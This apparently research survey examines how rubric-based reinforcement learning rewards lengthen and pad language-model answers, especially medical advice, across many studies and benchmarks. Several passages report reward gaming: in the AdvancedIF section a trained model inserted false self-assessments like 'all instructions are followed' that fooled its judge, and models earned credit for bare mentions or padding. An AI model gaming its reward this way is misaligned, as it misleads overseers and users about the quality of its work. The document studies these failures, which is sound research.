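| Same token limit for both models in a test | Which model does better in a fixed amount of space | Lengths can still differ, and some answers may stop mid-sentence |
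| Statistical correction of scores | Roughly how models compare if length itself earns no credit | Whether a shorter answer would have kept the important advice |
| Adding a fixed amount of text to existing answers | How added text changes a score for the same answer | What a model learns to write over hundreds of training steps |

### A lower limit during training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the additive training of its 4B model with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer instead of 8,192. The average answer was 6,800 characters long (about 1,100 words) instead of 11,700. Appropriateness still fell from 54.1 in the starting model to 27.1, close to the 26.0 under the higher limit. Coverage was 30.4, compared with 32.1 under the higher limit.

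The lower limit removed 56% of the text that training had added but recovered only 4% of the lost appropriateness. That recovery may be due to chance, since the scores of the three runs with the lower limit (25.1 to 28.7) overlap with those of the three standard runs (24.3 to 28.4). With Doubao-lite as the judge, the shorter answers scored slightly worse than the longer ones (68.2 versus 69.8).

The researchers conclude that length isn't the cause of the loss. However, the answers in their "length-matched" run match neither the starting model's 3,000 characters nor ProRubric's 9,800. The result supports their conclusion for answers between 6,800 and 11,700 characters, but most of the harm could happen between 3,000 and 6,800. In the emergency answer described earlier, the advice to call 911 came after 2,165 characters, so cutting text from the end would leave the advice just as hard to find.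 A judge that fails a referral for being buried in 11,700 characters might also fail it in 6,800.

It is also unclear how the lower limit shortened the answers. In the standard runs, answers lose reward if they exceed 4,096 tokens, a threshold the researchers set by subtracting 4,096 from the limit of 8,192. They report using the same deduction in every run with a rubric judge. If they kept the subtraction, the threshold in the shorter run was zero, and an answer of 1,700 tokens lost about 0.21 of its reward. The run would then have tested a direct penalty on every token, not just a lower limit. If they instead kept the threshold at 4,096, no answer could exceed it, so the deduction never applied.

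### The same limit in a test

The researchers also compared new answers, limited to 2,048 tokens, from models trained with additive rewards and models trained with ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wasn't given the rubric, chose the ProRubric answer in 83% of the decided medical pairs and 79% of the decided science pairs.

The limit probably cut off many answers. At four characters per token, 2,048 tokens is about 8,200 characters, while answers to medical questions normally averaged 11,700 characters for the additive model and 9,800 for ProRubric. More of the additive model's answers may therefore have stopped mid-sentence, and a judge could prefer ProRubric's answers just because more of them were complete. The researchers acknowledge that the limit doesn't equalize the actual lengths, but they don't report how many answers reached it. Repeating the comparison on pairs where both answers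 finished and had similar lengths would show whether the additive model still loses.

The 83% also comes from comparing two rubric-trained models. It is evidence that ProRubric's reward is better than the additive one, but it can't show whether additive training still makes answers worse than the starting model's at equal length.

A better design is to adjust the training methods until their answers are about equally long. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* for three methods of discouraging long answers in instruction following, dialogue and writing. With Qwen3-4B, they chose settings at which the three methods' answers averaged 2,824, 2,845 and 2,877 tokens, about a third less than the 4,207 tokens without length control. Their own method scored 32.3, the other two scored 29.2 and 29.1, and training without length control scored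 32.0.

The lengths are so close that they are unlikely to explain the three-point gap. But the main experiments used a reward model instead of rubrics, and the token counts include reasoning that readers may not see, so these results don't establish whether the loss remains in medical answers of similar length. The same design would work for rubric-trained medical models, with the starting model's length as the target.

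### Length and appropriateness across training runs

The ProRubric study also has runs whose answers stayed short because a KL penalty held the model near its starting point. At each position in an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's:

$$D = \sum_v \pi(v)\,\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_0(v)}$$

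Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability the trained model gives the piece $v$, and $\pi_0(v)$ is the probability the starting model gives it. If the starting model gives two possible words 50% each and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The training program multiplies an estimate of $D$ by a coefficient $\beta$ and adds the result to the quantity it minimizes. A larger $\beta$ penalizes changes from the starting model more heavily.

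The next table lists the 4B models by the average length of their medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored appropriateness and coverage. "Self-distillation" follows the judge-free imitation method of Rezaei and colleagues. The "directness criterion" is the one described earlier, which was added to cover directness, scope and fit.

| Training | Length (characters) | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
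| None (starting model) | 3,000 | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| ProRubric, β = 0.04 | 3,300 | 53.6 | 28.4 |
| Additive, β = 0.04 | 4,100 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Self-distillation | 4,700 | 41.7 | 25.6 |
| ProRubric, β = 0.01 | 4,900 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| Additive, half the token limit | 6,800 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| ProRubric, β = 0.005 | 9,100 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| ProRubric with directness criterion | 9,200 | 43.1 | 35.3 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
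| Grouped criteria, same wording | 10,400 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Additive with directness criterion | 10,600 | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| One overall rating | 10,700 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 11,500 | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Additive | 11,700 | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| RuscaRL | 11,900 | 26.7 | 32.1 |
| Additive, β = 0.01 | 12,300 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Additive, β = 0.005 | 12,700 | 25.8 | 28.8 |

Models with longer answers generally scored lower for appropriateness, with a correlation of about −0.85 across the 17 rows. Every model whose answers averaged under 5,000 characters scored above 40. This could mean that length causes most of the loss.

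However, the trained models with answers under 5,000 characters had either a fairly strong KL penalty or no training judge, and they gained little or no coverage. A model that has barely changed will keep both its short answers and its original way of handling the main decision, so the correlation would appear even if length had no effect on appropriateness.

With the strongest KL penalty (β = 0.04), the additive model kept about a third of its coverage gain (1.8 of 5.5 points) and suffered about a sixth of the appropriateness loss (4.8 of 28.1 points). The penalty therefore preserved more learning than the researchers suggest when they write that it restores appropriateness only by stopping learning. The trade-off looks worse in Doubao-lite's scores, which show about a fifth of the coverage gain and a third of the appropriateness loss.

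With smaller penalties, answers were long but coverage improved little. At β = 0.01, the additive model's answers were four times as long as the starting model's, an increase of 9,300 characters. Their HealthBench coverage was only 1.1 points higher when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5.1 points higher when scored by Doubao-lite.

Some rows also show differences that length can't explain. ProRubric with partial credit wrote answers of 11,500 characters, almost the same length as the additive model's 11,700, but scored 10.3 points higher for appropriateness. The additive model with half the token limit wrote answers 2,400 characters shorter than those of ProRubric with the directness criterion, but scored 16 points lower. Among long answers of similar length, what is rewarded still affects the score.

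It is less certain whether this matters as much among short answers. Before running the KL experiments, the researchers decided that ProRubric should beat additive training by at least 10 points at β = 0.005 and at least 5 at β = 0.04. The differences were 11.1 and 4.3, so ProRubric missed the second threshold. The researchers then limited their claim to models that still learn under the KL penalty, and they acknowledge choosing this limit after seeing the results. When both models wrote fairly short answers, only a small gap remained between them.

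The most useful missing experiment would test an additive model that gains as much coverage as the standard one in answers of about 3,000 characters. If its appropriateness stayed near 54, length would be the most likely main cause of the loss. If it fell to 26, the reward would be causing the loss even without the extra text.

### Length and preference without the rubric

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, report both answer length and rubric-free preferences for several rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same collection of medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues. With the standard additive reward, answers averaged 9,195 characters and won 3.1% of comparisons with the starting model, whose answers averaged 2,432. A new reward that also checks whether each sentence is necessary and correct produced answers averaging 3,533 characters, which won 68.0%.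 Two other rewards produced answers of about 6,700 characters, which won 14.3% and 20.7%.

Shorter answers did better, but this isn't a length-matched test. The reward changed along with the length, since the models with shorter answers were also trained to avoid errors. Some of the longest answers may have been incomplete, because 9,195 characters is about as much as the 2,000-token training limit allows.

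The judge's instructions may matter even more than length. These win rates come from GPT-5.4, using a prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues with instructions to mark answers down for padding and errors. Ryu and colleagues also tried a prompt from another study. The model whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, almost three times as long as the starting model's, won 20.7% of comparisons under the first prompt and 88.6% under the second.

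A judge may reject long answers under one set of instructions and strongly prefer them under another. The researchers left the standard additive model out of the second test because it had done so badly in the first. It is therefore hard to tell how much of its 3.1% win rate is due to worse medical advice and how much is due to the judge's instructions.

### Adding or removing text from existing answers

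Editing an answer avoids some of these problems because the question and the model stay the same. ProRubric tested whether position affected the reward by placing the same material either at the end of an answer or within its existing text.

An early comparison gave misleading results because the integrated version received much less new text (about 18% of the answer, compared with 50% in the other version). The results varied by 31 points across the four subjects. This spread disappeared when the researchers gave both versions the same length budget and kept only pairs whose lengths were within 25% of each other.

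| Subject and reward | Pairs | Text added at the end | Text worked in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine, additive | 35 | +41.4 | +40.3 |
| Medicine, ProRubric | 35 | +48.8 | +52.1 |
| Science, additive | 108 | +19.5 | +18.4 |
| Science, ProRubric | 108 | +28.9 | +28.5 |

The added material raised both rewards by a lot, but its position made little difference. In writing and dialogue, the two positions differed by 4 to 12 points. The researchers don't attribute this gap to position, because the integrated versions were 14% to 17% longer, which is enough to account for it.

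The test has several limits. Only 12% to 36% of questions allowed both kinds of edit, and the researchers matched the pairs after making the edits. This selection favored shorter original answers in medicine and longer ones in the other subjects. The edits made answers 68% to 105% longer instead of the planned 50%. With only 35 medical pairs, the test could easily miss moderate differences.

The figures in the table measure how the training reward scores answers, but not how easily a patient can find the main advice. A reward that gives the same credit for text anywhere in an answer doesn't favor answers that put the urgent part first, but position could matter a great deal to someone reading on a phone during an emergency.

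Ryu and colleagues instead took 40 medical answers from the starting model, 723 sentences in total, and deleted the sentences their method had marked as unnecessary. The rubric score barely changed until about 40% of the sentences were gone, so a good deal of the text earned no credit even before rubric training. Repeating this with the much longer answers of an additively trained model would show how much of the new text the score depends on. Finding out whether readers needed any of the deleted sentences would require a separate check.

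### Correcting the score after the fact

Benchmark developers have begun to correct for length when they report scores. OpenAI introduced such a correction in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of conversations with clinicians, and extended it to the original HealthBench in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rises with length. It then subtracts that amount:

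$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

where $s$ is the original score out of 100, $L$ is the length of the final answer in characters, and $c$ is the number of points per 500 characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. The value of $c$ is lowest, at 0.20, for HealthBench Consensus, the set of criteria behind the appropriateness score. It is 2.99 for the original HealthBench, 3.92 for its Hard selection and 1.47 for the Professional benchmark.

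The correction can reverse a ranking. These are OpenAI's HealthBench results for five of its own models:

| Model | Original score | Length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest original score but the lowest adjusted score. Its answers were 2,222 characters over the neutral length, so the adjustment subtracts 2.99 × 2,222/500, or 13.3 points.

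The same correction removes the whole gain in coverage for the model that the ProRubric study trained with ProRubric at β = 0.04. The starting model scored 26.6 with answers of about 3,000 characters, and the trained model scored 28.4 with about 3,300. After the correction, both score 20.6. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI derived $c$ from its own, much stronger models and used a newer version of the benchmark. A small model might gain less from writing more, in which case the correction subtracts too much.

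The formula gives an impossible score for the longest answers. The additive model in the ProRubric study scored 32.1 for coverage with answers of 11,700 characters, and subtracting 58 points gives −25.9. The added text therefore can't have raised the score by 58 points. A straight line fitted to one range of lengths may be badly wrong far outside it.

The correction for HealthBench Consensus is small, and OpenAI's models scored slightly higher on these criteria when they wrote more. If the same slope applied to the additive model, its 8,700 extra characters would have raised its appropriateness score by about 3.5 points, but the score fell by 28.1. This suggests that longer answers don't automatically fail the criteria. However, the OpenAI models in the system card scored about 95 and averaged at most about 4,200 characters on this test, so this is limited evidence about weaker models writing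 answers almost three times as long.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a similar correction but sets the neutral length at the median length of ten models' normal answers, which was 1,151 characters for its standardized cases. Changing the neutral length shifts every score by the same number of points, so it usually leaves rankings unchanged. The benchmark also gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, however short it is.

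NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) presents its main results without correcting for answer length. KMed-31B is a medical model trained partly with rubric-based RL, and its uncorrected HealthBench Professional score is higher than that of every other open-weight model in the report's comparison. When it reasons before answering, it scores 59.18, compared with 41.97 for the model it was built from. OpenAI's length correction would subtract about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters its answers run beyond 2,000.

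All of these corrections apply to evaluation and not to the training reward, so a model trained to collect rubric points will still write long answers that patients have to read. The corrections can affect developers' choices, however. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system in which several model agents work on a medical question. Its developers knew how HealthBench Professional penalizes length and told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which avoids about 4.7 points of penalty.

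The team also found that answers can be too short. On 525 questions, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score (0.47 out of 1) because they left out content that the rubric required. Answers between 2,000 and 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. The questions differed between these groups, so length may not explain the whole gap. The team still instructed the system to keep drug doses and warning signs and to cut introductions and filler.

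## What happened in instruction following, writing, science and research answers?

Outside medicine, additive training didn't always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it made writing more appropriate, and it reduced the appropriateness of science and dialogue answers much less than that of medical answers. Science answers also lengthened less than medical answers in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. Few average lengths are available for these subjects, so much of the evidence on padding comes from example answers, corrected scores and judges' verdicts.

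### Instruction following

In instruction following, the rubric restates the user's request. One user asks for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party, with a first paragraph of about 50 words, no green costumes and only five exclamation marks, and each of these becomes a criterion. Extra content should earn less under such a rubric than under a medical one, which lists facts the user never asked for. Some of the criteria also limit length directly.

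In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with rubrics of this kind. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the model still learned to raise its reward by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which the training judge sometimes accepted as true.

The researchers responded by training a better judge on experts' verdicts and adding two criteria to every rubric. The original judge, an untuned copy of Llama 4 Maverick, agreed with experts at an F1 of 0.515. The retrained judge reached 0.728, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini (0.723). The first new criterion requires the response to be clean, without oddities such as very verbose self-evaluation. The second requires it to be complete, with a last sentence that isn't cut off. This second criterion probably also discourages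 length, since an answer that runs into the token limit will usually stop mid-sentence.

In one example, a teacher asked for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the two extra criteria wrote one line of introduction and five jokes. The model trained without them added a note after most of the jokes explaining which requirements the joke met, then a paragraph on how well the set followed the instructions. It then revised one joke, printed the full set twice more and began a fourth copy. The added text is clearly padding, because a teacher has no use for it.

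The party invitation turned out similarly under the untuned judge. The model finished it, counted too many exclamation marks, rewrote it three times and began a fourth rewrite. Under the retrained judge, the model wrote the invitation once and stopped, but it used ten exclamation marks, twice the number allowed, so a cleaner answer doesn't necessarily follow instructions better.

He et al. report that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. They support this with a qualitative comparison, but don't measure answer lengths or count the answers that contained self-praise. In a later count on IFEval, 133 of 541 answers from one trained model ended with a summary or self-assessment, which suggests that the behavior can be common when nothing in the reward discourages it.

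These results also show that a reward can encourage padding even when it doesn't add up scores for separate criteria. An all-or-nothing reward gives no partial credit, but an extra sentence can still raise it from 0 to 1 by persuading the judge that a doubtful criterion is met.

He et al. compared their all-or-nothing reward with one based on the fraction of criteria met, which is equivalent to an additive reward with equal weights. On AdvancedIF, a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with human-written rubrics, the starting model met every criterion in 51.4% of cases. All-or-nothing training raised this to 58.1%, and fractional training to 53.6%. The benchmark counts only complete successes, so it favors a model trained for complete success. On instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, however, fractional training scored 64.4% and all-or-nothing training 56.4%. A mixture of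 the two rewards reportedly scored 55.7% overall, but its three category scores average 52.8%, so it is uncertain whether the mixture did better than the fractional reward.

### Checklist scores corrected for length

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports its main comparisons with and without corrections instead of average lengths. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers, ranked by a checklist. Every checklist included the requirement, described earlier, that answers avoid excessive or off-topic information, so the reward already penalized some padding.

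The table shows results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. AlpacaEval's length control is the correction Dubois and colleagues introduced, and Arena-Hard's style control corrects for both length and formatting. Skywork is a reward model trained on preferences.

| Training signal | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Style-controlled |
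|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| Checklist | 36.2 | 37.1 | 54.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 44.8 | 41.5 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 28.8 | 33.4 | 51.0 | 44.4 |

On AlpacaEval, correcting for length cut the gain from checklist training from 2.7 points to 0.9 and the reward model's gain from 11.3 points to 5.3, removing more than half of each. On Arena-Hard, correcting for length instead increased the checklist model's gain from 3.3 points to 5.6. The benchmarks use different questions and different corrections, and their scores are not enough to calculate how much longer the answers became. They do show that checklist training had some benefit beyond length, at least on Arena-Hard.

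Two features of this method probably limited growth in answer length. Training used only answers the starting model had already written, two per prompt, whereas GRPO samples from the model as it changes and can reinforce ever longer answers. The checklists were also made differently, by a language model that looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways a response might fail. This naturally produces criteria that penalize faults.

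One of the published examples is a question about how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects the command of fire service incidents. Two of the five criteria in its checklist, one for leaving out irrelevant information and one for being concise, carry 150 of the 420 points, or 36%. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, all the criteria that check for the absence of something carried 8.6%. A single example can't establish the average for the 130,000 checklists, but it shows that a checklist can also give points for leaving things out.

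### Dialogue

In the ProRubric study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the 4B models' answers to 200 prompts per subject on the four general criteria described earlier, including the one against repetition and unhelpful material (the redundancy criterion).

| Subject | Starting score | Change, additive | Change, ProRubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
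| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

These are averages over three training runs. The additive results had the same sign in all three runs for every subject.

In dialogue, most of the 7.1-point fall came from the redundancy criterion. Each criterion makes up a quarter of the score, so a 28-point fall in that pass rate alone would account for the whole loss. The trained model became more repetitive or less focused, but there is little sign that it stopped answering the user's question.

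Judges that compared whole answers without a rubric mostly favored the trained model despite this trade-off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 138 of 300 pairs and the starting model in 45, with ties or inconsistent verdicts in the rest. GPT-5.6-luna was more evenly split, preferring the trained model in 99 pairs and the starting model in 81. On Arena-Hard, the trained model's score rose from 12.9 to 17.3. A user with a general question may well tolerate a few unnecessary paragraphs in return for a fuller answer, and these results are consistent with that.

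### Writing

Writing is the clearest success for additive training. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model's text in 266 of 300 pairs and the starting model's in four. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model 292 times and never chose the starting model. Scores rose from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench, which writes criteria for each task, and from 27.9 to 35.0 on a creative writing benchmark. The appropriateness score and two unrelated judges all favor the trained model in writing, whereas they all favored the starting model in medicine. Language models made all these judgments, and no human readers compared the texts.

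The ProRubric study tentatively suggests that a trained writing model works new material into its text instead of adding it at the end. If so, the additions would make a story read better, whereas an extra list at the end of a medical answer would make that answer read worse.

The study's test of position, described earlier, gives this idea little support because it found no clear effect of position on the reward in any subject. The test also examined edits to the starting model's answers. Checking the explanation would require looking at where the new material sits in the trained writing model's texts, which the study doesn't report.

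The improvement may have simpler explanations. Someone who asks for a short story or a report expects some length and detail, so a sparse draft fails the request in a way that a short medical answer doesn't. The starting model also had more room to improve in writing, where its score of 38.9 was the lowest of the four subjects. The study doesn't break the writing score down by criterion, so it's unclear whether the trained texts were less repetitive or just much better at fitting the task.

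Even in writing, longer texts didn't always score higher. A model trained to imitate the answers released with RubricHub wrote texts 19% to 55% longer than ProRubric's on the writing benchmarks but scored lower on WritingBench (63.9, compared with 67.1 for ProRubric).

### Changing the formula in other subjects

The study also tested other ways of using the same criteria in these subjects. The next table gives the appropriateness scores from one training run of each.

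| Training reward | Dialogue | Science | Writing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 45.6 | 52.2 | 38.9 |
| Additive | 38.2 | 41.0 | 58.4 |
| Grouped, same wording | 45.9 | 43.6 | 59.9 |
| One overall rating | 43.8 | 44.2 | 66.0 |
| ProRubric | 44.9 | 51.0 | 64.1 |

In dialogue, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered the whole loss. This is stronger evidence against summing the criteria than the medical results, where the same change recovered only about a third of the loss. In science, it recovered less than a quarter. An overall rating did little better there, gaining 3.2, 1.8 and 0.5 points over additive training in three runs.

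ProRubric did much better in science, averaging 7.5 points above additive training. Its rewriting of the criteria can't explain the whole gain, because restating each science criterion separately in the same style added only about two points. The study's explanation is that science criteria often demand whole derivations, and a judge struggles to check several of them at once in their original wording. That is plausible but untested. The results do support the simpler conclusion that adding up the verdicts explains much less of the loss in science than in dialogue.

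### Science

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,806 science questions with the same settings as their medical runs. Answers became 2.4 times as long under the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and 1.6 times as long under the strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The paper gives only these ratios, so smaller growth than in the medical runs could be partly because science answers were longer to begin with. The next table shows the growth in all four runs and the change in the overall rating, from 1 to 7, that judges gave without the rubric.

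| Run | Growth in length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1× | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8× | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4× | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6× | −0.31 |

Growth in length alone doesn't explain these losses. Science answers grew less after training with the weak judge than medical answers did after training with the strong judge, but their quality fell considerably more. In both subjects, the weak judge led to longer and worse answers.

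Undeserved credit from the judge can't explain all of the growth either. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel of frontier models did not give on 19.8% of the science criteria and 10.3% of the medical ones. If undeserved credit were the main cause of longer answers, science answers should have grown more than medical answers under this judge, but they grew less. Something else about the questions or their rubrics must also affect length.

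Answers grew longer in the weak-judge science run, but the panel confirmed little improvement. It credited them with 30.2% of the rubric's weight at the start, 35.7% at the highest point (step 250) and 35.3% at step 450. Even in the strong-judge run, the best of the four, answers won only 37.6% of comparisons with the starting model's answers when the judge had no rubric.

### When the same judge prefers an answer and faults it

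The science results in the ProRubric study look more favorable. The study measured coverage on ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 research questions from 75 fields. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ResearchQA's rubrics come partly from survey papers and have about 7.5 criteria per question, which check for facts, comparisons, depth and references. After additive training, coverage rose from 51.8 to 62.9 with the 4B model and from 55.9 to 65.8 with the 8B model. The 4B model's gain is equivalent to fully meeting about 0.8 more criteria per question.

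The researchers also had judges compare three trained models' answers to 100 ResearchQA questions without using a rubric. The judges disagreed almost completely.

| Judge | Starting model wins | Tie or inconsistent | Trained model wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored these answers one criterion at a time, and those scores got worse after training. Among the answers it preferred, the trained models passed the redundancy criterion 0% to 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the starting model. It therefore preferred these answers even though it marked nearly all of them as repetitive or padded. The comparison instructions list avoiding unnecessary length last, so a judge can decide that completeness matters more. GPT-5.6-luna had the same instructions but evidently weighed them differently.

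The separate criteria help distinguish padding from dilution. On these questions, the trained models' pass rate fell by 35 to 36 points on the redundancy criterion and by 14 to 18 points on fitting the user's circumstances, but rose by one point on putting the main request first. These three changes account for nearly all of the 12- to 13-point fall in the average, so the pass rate for separating supported claims from uncertain ones can't have changed much. The science answers contained more superfluous text but still put the main answer first, whereas the emergency advice in medical answers could be more than a page down.

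Conciseness probably counted for little during training. The ProRubric study took its 18,333 science questions and rubrics from a collection by Gunjal and colleagues. Under their instructions for generating rubrics, a conciseness criterion is optional and is added only where brevity is valued.

Some evidence suggests that training improved more than presentation. The 8B model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, rose from 42.9 to 49.8. Extra facts earn no credit on this test, though writing more may help a model work out the answer when its separate reasoning is switched off. The 4B model's average rose from 41.1 to 44.7, but its three runs scored 46.8, 48.0 and 39.4, so that gain is uncertain.

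### Naming an item or adding real content

A rubric reward might encourage empty mentions or real content that nobody needs. To separate the two, the ProRubric study extended two of its medical edits to the other subjects, again using the starting model's answers to 300 questions in each subject. One edit names a checklist item without analysing it. In an invented example, it adds "pneumonia" to an answer about a cough without saying how likely it is or how to recognize it. The other adds a substantial passage that is correct and relevant but that no criterion covers.

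The researchers then measured how much each edit changed the additive reward, on a 100-point scale, and the pass rate for the redundancy criterion, in percentage points.

| Subject | Reward: name an item | Reward: add substance | Naming as a share of substance | Naming left reward unchanged | Redundancy pass rate: name | Redundancy pass rate: substance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 32% | 37 of 300 | −17.0 | −25.0 |
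| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 13% | 66 of 300 | −29.2 | −33.6 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 7% | 71 of 300 | −25.6 | −37.5 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −8% | 195 of 300 | −26.8 | −31.9 |

Naming an item brought a large reward only in medicine. In science, it left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, because criteria can require more than a mention. For example, one criterion requires deriving the lowest energy at which a particle reaction can occur, starting from a quantity that combines energy and momentum, so an answer can't meet it just by mentioning that quantity. The changes for writing and science are too close to zero to count as real effects.

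Substantial additions raised the reward in all four subjects and reduced the redundancy pass rate by more than naming did. The researchers conclude that additive rewards cause two problems. The first occurs when a mention is enough to meet a criterion, because the easiest addition then has no substance. The second is that the model can add more than the reader wants, even when the criteria force it to add real content. Both problems occur in medicine but only the second in science, which fits the larger fall in medicine.

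The explanation works less well for the other subjects. Naming earned more reward in dialogue than in science, yet appropriateness fell less in dialogue. In writing, substantial additions earned nearly as much as in medicine and hurt the redundancy score most. Based on the test, appropriateness in writing should have fallen after training, but it rose by 16 points. The test shows which single edits a reward favors at the start of training, but a model may learn something quite different over 300 steps.

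It is also odd that material no criterion required can raise the reward by 10 to 23 points. The additive formula adds nothing for unlisted content, so the reward can rise only if the judge marks more criteria as met. Perhaps the passages met some criteria by accident, which would call for different criteria, or perhaps a fuller answer made the judge more lenient, which would call for a better judge.

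The subjects' rubrics also differ. Science questions had about 7.5 criteria each, some with negative weights, while questions in the other subjects had 27 to 32, all with positive weights. The study acknowledges that four subjects aren't enough to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric. Training on science questions with long lists of facts to mention, or on medical questions with a few demanding criteria, would test this more directly.

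### Research reports

"Deep research" systems, which search the web and write up what they find, normally produce long reports. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for such systems, compared reports from three commercial products and found average lengths of about 7,500 words for Gemini, 6,300 for ChatGPT and 1,800 for Perplexity. The average Gemini report takes about half an hour to read and is almost four times as long as the longest average medical answers in the ProRubric study.

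Longer reports tended to meet more of the benchmark's criteria. *ResearchRubrics* attributes this partly to the real information they contain, because its judges check individual criteria instead of giving an overall impression. Checking criteria separately makes judges less likely to reward length itself, but it doesn't rule out padding, because a report can meet a criterion in one sentence and surround it with ten unnecessary ones. The medical edits also showed that such judges can give credit for a bare mention. The reports came from finished products whose training is unknown, so the comparison can't show that rubric rewards made the reports long.

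*DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research model with rubrics that change during training. It instructs the model to give evidence for every non-trivial claim, attach each citation to the exact words that the source supports, and leave filler uncited. A reader or a program can then see how much of a long report makes sourced claims and how much is only transition or repetition, but the citations don't show whether the reader needed those claims.

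### When the reader wants breadth

Detail that would dilute a medical answer can be what the reader of a research answer needs. A parent deciding whether to go to hospital needs the decision first. A researcher starting a literature review wants to know about the unusual method as well as the three common ones, and can skim a long answer to find it. Omitting a method may be worse for the researcher than adding a page.

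In the ProRubric study, training with a grouped reward gave more focused answers but slightly lower scores on ResearchQA than additive training. The grouped-reward model tended to summarize the main methods and sometimes left out niche cases that the additive model listed. At 4B, ProRubric scored 61.1 and additive training 62.9, and at 8B the scores were 64.9 and 65.8. Across the three 4B runs, ProRubric was level in one, 1.3 points behind in another and 4.1 behind in the third, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

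The trained models' near-zero pass rate for redundancy is hard to interpret because the criterion covers both repetition and unhelpful material. A reader who wants an exhaustive survey would object to the repetition but might welcome much of what the judge counted as unhelpful. Scoring the two separately would show how much of the extra text such a reader could use.

Answers can also be broad at a limited length. In the study of research plans described earlier, experts preferred the rubric-trained model's more thorough plans, and both models normally stayed under 750 words.

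## Which training runs kept answers short, and at what cost?

The clearest medical example of rubric training that shortened answers is *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), in which the model's average final answer fell from 683 tokens to 364 and its scores improved. Other researchers rewarded brevity, deducted points for wrong content, added a criterion on directness or penalized every token of reasoning. Some of these methods barely shortened answers, and one set of runs removed much of the starting model's ability to follow instructions.

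### Answers that shrank by almost half

Yang and colleagues work at Optum AI, a health technology company. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on HealthBench conversations about health data, such as requests to turn rough notes into a clinical record. They grouped the physicians' criteria for these conversations by meaning and condensed them into 29 general ones. For each conversation, a language model selects the criteria that apply, about 11.5 on average. The reward is

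$$r = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s_c$$

where $C$ is the set of selected criteria. The score $s_c$ is +1 if the answer meets a desirable criterion, −1 if it commits a fault that a criterion describes, and 0 otherwise. All criteria have equal weight.

The researchers compared this reward with two others. One used the same five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, for every conversation, and the other used the physicians' original criteria for each one.

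| Training reward | Final answer (tokens) | Change | Reasoning (tokens) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 683 | – | 536 | – |
| Five fixed qualities | 601 | −12% | 503 | −6% |
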